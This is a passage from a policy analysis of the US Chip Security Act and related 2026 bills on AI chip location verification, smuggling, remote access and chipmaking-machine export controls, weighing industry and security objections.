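| Methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Site audits, written statements by trusted companies, timed replies to a landmark server, or others that Commerce approves |
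| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion | Exporters must report credible signs of it | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study it | Commerce has no duty to study or require it |

Many of these changes date from a July 2025 redraft, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), which allowed audits and extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters could have complied with that version through audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and the industry's comments, according to the House Foreign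 Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The narrower coverage excludes people who buy a powerful graphics card for games, but also customers who have bought such cards in bulk and connected them for AI training.

The June version makes verification easier by changing the focus from a chip's location to its diversion to a country of concern. These countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. A landmark server can often rule out China without establishing whether a chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, which would be enough under this version.

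Commerce could also require different methods from different companies. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Germany might only have to certify from time to time that all its chips are still there, while a new company in Malaysia might have to answer timed challenges. This would save established companies a lot of work. But Commerce could also write a lenient rule that required only occasional audits of every company. That might not be enough, because the conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared dummy servers for two audits.

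The June version of the bill weakens the duty to report diversion by letting Commerce decide whether to impose it, but broadens what exporters would have to report. Under the original bill, export licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. A chip that merely stopped responding might not have counted. If Commerce required reports under the June version, exporters would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, even if the check failed because a smuggler had unplugged the chip.

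The bill also orders several studies. In the June version, Commerce would first compare the available methods and their costs, and report to Congress within 210 days of the signing. Proposed rules would be due within 270 days of the signing and final rules within a year. Commerce would then look for better methods, first within two years of the signing and then annually for three more years. It could make exporters adopt them up to two years after each study. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, a stronger method identified at the end of 2028 might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, when today's chips will be several generations old.

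The original list of studies also covered ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions, which could mean disabling it. The July redraft dropped both. Since then, the text has stated that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Location checks required under the bill would therefore have to rely on the root of trust already on the chip. These provisions do not forbid Commerce from requiring such features under its other powers.

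The June version has two more gaps. It puts no requirements on chips inside the United States, so a buyer there who smuggled chips out directly would probably never have installed a tracker. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, which would be awkward but not difficult for an administration that wanted a waiver.

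### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so legislators try to attach other bills to it. In July 2026 the Chip Security Act went into a package of proposed changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking machines. *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, called this a big win for China hawks. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to include them.

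They have agreed to include all three, according to people familiar with the talks whom Eastland quotes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. The bills reportedly changed very little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it.

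A measure can still be dropped from a defence bill at a late stage. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers the first chance to buy AI chips. This time Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, who is not a relative, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Foster said the affair had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the chip provisions in the final bill.

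President Trump had not spoken in favour of the three bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for exploring location checks, and the White House had added its own provisions to the AI Overwatch Act.

### Would tracking allow more sales?

Supporters argue that better tracking would let the United States sell more chips to more countries. BIS has to decide whether to license a sale to, say, a new data centre in Malaysia without knowing whether the chips will stay there. If it cannot find out later, refusing is the safe choice. Reliable checks would let it approve honest buyers. In the original bill, the sponsors predicted "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

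This is a good argument, but the bill doesn't oblige Commerce to relax anything. The June version only requires Commerce to include in its reports any recommendations it has for more flexible export rules. Buyers would accept the checks first and might get easier access later, if Commerce decided to allow it. An administration that distrusted the buyers could keep both the checks and the old restrictions. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to increase the number of licences that BIS denies, presumably because the checks would expose problems that it now misses.

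The case for the bill as a measure against smuggling is stronger. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, argues that the security measures would make existing export controls more effective. BIS has too few officers to visit most buyers, and tracking would give it at least some information about each of them. The costs also look modest. For companies that don't need a licence, the main new duty is to supply information to Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, its threshold for a large burden on business. It did not count what licensed exporters would spend on the checks themselves, because export licences already come with conditions.

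### Objections from the industry and from security specialists

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. One demonstration on H100s, without published error rates, is weak evidence for requiring checks on every exported AI chip. Even rare failures would create a lot of work. If a million chips abroad had to respond once a month and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a month, or 100 for each of the ten employees it is expected to need. Exporters would also have to investigate them.

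The later drafts address much of this objection. Commerce would study the methods before choosing one, and companies would have time to repair a failed check. Where timing doesn't work, as in Hanoi, Commerce could accept audits. The industry could still reasonably ask for a trial in a few data centres before the rule applied everywhere, because 210 days is a short time to test a worldwide system.

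Security specialists worry that attackers could exploit a tracking feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips are used in American government, military and infrastructure systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the feature might be able to locate, disrupt or disable those chips. The paper criticizes the Senate's original bill, particularly its proposed study of ways to change how smuggled chips function.

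That danger is much smaller under the June version, which doesn't order that study. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, and software experts have said that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. But a program that reports on every server adds software that can have bugs. The bill also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. That record would be very useful to a foreign spy agency, which could steal all of it from one place. The June text tells Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops the later, enhanced methods, but has no equivalent instruction for the first ones.

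Foreign buyers may also object. Republic World reports that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors. Buyers in India or the Gulf might dislike an American agency keeping a list of their computers, and some could choose a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. Few suppliers could replace Nvidia at present, so most buyers would probably accept the checks.

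### Nvidia changes its position

In October 2026, Nvidia was still playing down smuggling, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae. On 30 November it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. It also said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips countries of concern may buy and how many, IANS reported.

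Nvidia's announcement makes it harder for the industry to call tracking unworkable, but it doesn't prove that tracking works, because Nvidia has not explained how audits will confirm a chip's location. The announced policy also covers fewer buyers than the Chip Security Act would. A company can drop its own policy when political attention moves elsewhere, whereas exporters would commit an offence if they ignored a rule under the Act.

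Nvidia's position on rented chips changed more. It had been one of the strongest opponents in Washington of limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Korea Times. It now backs a law that would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, according to CBS News. The company is also creating a chief compliance officer role that will report to Huang and the board. That could help if the officer can stop a large sale even when a board member wants it to go ahead, as one at Super Micro allegedly did.

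### What the other measures add

Instead of smuggling 10,000 Blackwell chips, a Chinese company could rent them in Malaysia, hope that the US government licenses a sale, or buy Chinese chips made with foreign equipment. Tracking chips doesn't address these alternatives, so Congress and the Commerce Department have separate measures for them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, is also aimed at smuggling and would reward informants who report export violations. An informant can explain who took a chip that tracking shows is missing, and where it went. A scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro involves people who forge documents, repack boxes and set up dummy servers, and any of them might talk for enough money. Rewards would also work for chips that are too old to track. They would be less useful where everyone involved lives in China and doesn't want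 to deal with American officials.

The version of the **AI Overwatch Act** for the defence bill would bar the administration from approving sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. The H200, which the administration already licenses, falls below that level. Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want China to have Blackwell-level chips, so the ban would mainly prevent him from changing his mind.

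The House version, as introduced, would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences for China. Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, so lawmakers would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The notice might still discourage some approvals by making them public before the chips leave.

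Remote access is a legal problem because export controls were written for goods that cross a border, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur stays there when a company in Shanghai rents it. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 addresses this by regulating the data centre. Kasanmascheff explains that the rule covers new shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and that it can also cover chips an operator already has and starts using for such a customer. Without the second provision, data centres in Southeast Asia could have kept renting out chips they had bought before the rule.

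The rule applies beyond Southeast Asia, but the region has the most to lose, since its data centres have served many Chinese customers. The rule now restricts business like Megaspeed's large contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for renting chips when their use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis than a rule about shipments and make them harder to challenge in court. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access.

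Both approaches depend on the data centre knowing who its customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Singapore with local directors, or spread its work over multiple data centres so that none supplied a significant amount of computing power. To detect either scheme, someone has to trace the payments or notice that several small customers are training the same model.

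### Chipmaking machines and America's allies

The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which China needs to build its own AI chips. The name stands for "Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The United States doesn't make all the machines, so the restrictions would also need to cover companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials would first negotiate with these companies' governments. If those governments did not adopt matching controls, reportedly within 150 days, the administration would apply American rules to the companies' sales.

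European governments object to having export controls imposed on them. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that allies should discuss and agree on the controls instead, according to Politico reporting in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. He privately urged ministers to keep their criticism quiet to avoid a reaction from Washington. A senior official from one EU country said the White House had answered European complaints by blaming Congress. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor, said no when asked whether he would accept milder terms to protect European industry.

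The Netherlands and Japan negotiated export limits on advanced chipmaking machines with the Biden administration, and the Dutch government has since tried to get other EU countries to adopt similar controls. But the EU handles trade policy while its members handle export controls, so neither the Dutch government nor the European Commission can easily negotiate for the whole EU. The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake, since ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

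Japan appears more hopeful. Its government and companies had the impression from talks in Congress that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions. Eastland reports that they did on one, replacing an earlier draft's ban on companies servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission. That still gives Washington a powerful tool, because China already has many of these machines and they need regular maintenance.

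Allied support matters because when only one country applies a control, customers buy from competitors elsewhere. American pressure may get allied governments to comply in the short term. But those governments also have to police chip diversion on their own territory and share what they learn about smugglers, and they may put less effort into both if they think the rules are unfair.

### Do controls help Chinese chipmakers?

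Huang argues that a complete ban on sales to China could speed up the development of competing Chinese processors, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia order from Huawei, which then has more money for research, and more programmers write software for its chips. After some years, Huawei could have a good product to sell in other countries too, and the United States would have lost both the sales and its influence over how China builds AI.

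The first step is surely right, but the later steps depend on what limits Chinese production. If Huawei could easily make more chips and lacked only customers, a ban would increase its output at once. If a shortage of factories and machines limits production, more orders mostly lengthen waiting lists and raise prices, although the profits can pay for expansion later.

The evidence so far suggests that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can produce. Its expected output for 2026 is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and few Chinese buyers would pay smugglers' prices for Nvidia's chips if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality. If Nvidia's output grows 2.3-fold each year, as the total computing power of its chips has so far, Huawei's would have to grow more than fourfold each year to match it in five years. But Huawei could supply most of the Chinese market, which is the one Huang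 is worried about, well before then.

Selling Nvidia chips to China might not hold Huawei back. If the US commerce secretary is right about why Beijing blocked H200 purchases, China will support Huawei whether or not Nvidia may sell there. Huang's argument still has some force, because cheap, plentiful Nvidia chips would give private Chinese companies less reason to switch to Huawei. But those chips would also give Chinese developers much more computing power now, while any delay to Huawei is uncertain.

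The objection is strongest against a policy that bans selling chips to China but allows selling it the machines that make them. Chinese chipmakers would then have a protected market and the means to supply it. The Match Act would restrict the machines too, which is why Ricketts defends it as a way to stop equipping China's chip industry. But the same objection applies to restricting the machines, since Chinese toolmakers would get orders that used to go to ASML. Advanced machines are probably even harder to copy than chips, but over ten or fifteen years the controls could give China a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off.

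The concern about pushing Chinese buyers towards Huawei is a weak objection to the Chip Security Act, which doesn't ban any sale that is legal today. The Act would have that effect only by reducing the number of smuggled chips. Anyone who opposes it for this reason has to argue that smuggling is good for the United States, and Nvidia doesn't argue that.

### What became of the 2024 recommendations

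CNAS's 2024 report on secure chips recommended that the White House set up an interagency working group to get security mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, would lead the group. The report also called for public research funding and for easier exports to reward companies that built in the mechanisms.

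The government has carried out little of this. No president appears to have created the working group. The AI Action Plan took up the narrower idea of location checks, and the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments about them. That would be a start on the common standards chip makers need. If each company designed its own signed reply, every landmark server would have to support all of them, and a weak design could go unnoticed.

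Under the June version of the bill, Commerce would identify useful research directions and find incentives, but the bill provides no research budget. Britain's agency ARIA has gone further by funding the design of a sealed processor that could enforce rules on an AI chip. The US government has also not yet rewarded better chip security with easier exports. The January 2026 rule on the H200 attached conditions to sales in China, but it did not favour more secure chips. CNAS's central proposal, the operating licence, is no closer to becoming law, although Foster has promised a bill in 2027.

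Some of the delay is defensible. In 2024 nobody had shown that a chip could withstand attacks by its owner, and the attacks published since then suggest that Congress was right not to require more than the hardware could do. But that is also a reason to have started the research in 2024, since CNAS expected it to take years.

### Testing, intelligence and the government's own systems

Governments could pay people to attack these protections before anyone relies on them. Companies pay researchers for finding some flaws, but often not much. Google paid only $600 for GPUBreach. Intel and AMD don't promise to protect server memory against physical attacks, so they have little reason to fund a search for more of them. But those attacks matter to a government that wants chips to resist a hostile owner. The June version of the Chip Security Act requires Commerce's later studies to estimate the cost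 of defeating the tracking methods on a large scale. That estimate would be much more reliable if Commerce gave several teams a rack of chips and paid whoever moved one without being detected.

AI laboratories need spy agencies to tell them things a company can't easily find out, such as which foreign groups are targeting it and what tools they use. American agencies tried to share such knowledge in their public warning about Chinese distillation campaigns, though some of its details were wrong. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which collects reports of cyber threats from companies and sends warnings and fixes to defenders, according to Senator Jim Banks' website. It is meant for operators of critical infrastructure and others who have to fix flaws quickly. A laboratory trying to stop a state from stealing its weights also needs classified information,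 and some of its staff would need security clearances to receive it.

Laboratories may also hesitate to warn each other, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption in an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which was printed in the Congressional Record. The exemption would let companies exchange information in good faith about serious AI security risks, including the copying of weights and systematic querying to distil a model. This would help companies deal with a distiller who spreads requests over several of them. They could also agree to delay or limit a model for security reasons if they notified the attorney general first. They could not fix prices or divide up markets, and would have to prove their good faith if someone sued. Cloud companies would still be bound by their privacy promises to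 customers, so some of the most useful records might stay private. When the amendment was printed, the Senate had accepted it for possible consideration but had not adopted it.

The government also has its own AI systems to protect. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. The defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 required a Pentagon-wide policy for secure use of AI, staff training in recognising AI's weaknesses, a cybersecurity framework for AI systems, and a team to assess the models the Pentagon buys. That team has until June 2027 to complete its standards, which must include security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

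These standards could also improve security outside the Pentagon, because a laboratory that has to meet them for a military contract may find it easier to protect its weights the same way for all its customers. The Pentagon could pay part of the cost through the contract, which would provide some of the public support that Jeffrey Ladish thought the highest security level would need. But companies might improve security only for the Pentagon's copy of the weights, in which case a thief could steal the same weights from a less secure copy.

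Federal agencies will also have to check where their chips come from. A 2022 law bars them from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese companies, including the chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and regulators proposed detailed rules in February 2026. Congress feared that an adversary could plant hidden access in a chip during production, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. Chinese regulators fear the same about Nvidia's chips, and every tracking feature the US government requires will make it harder for Nvidia to convince them that its chips have no hidden access.
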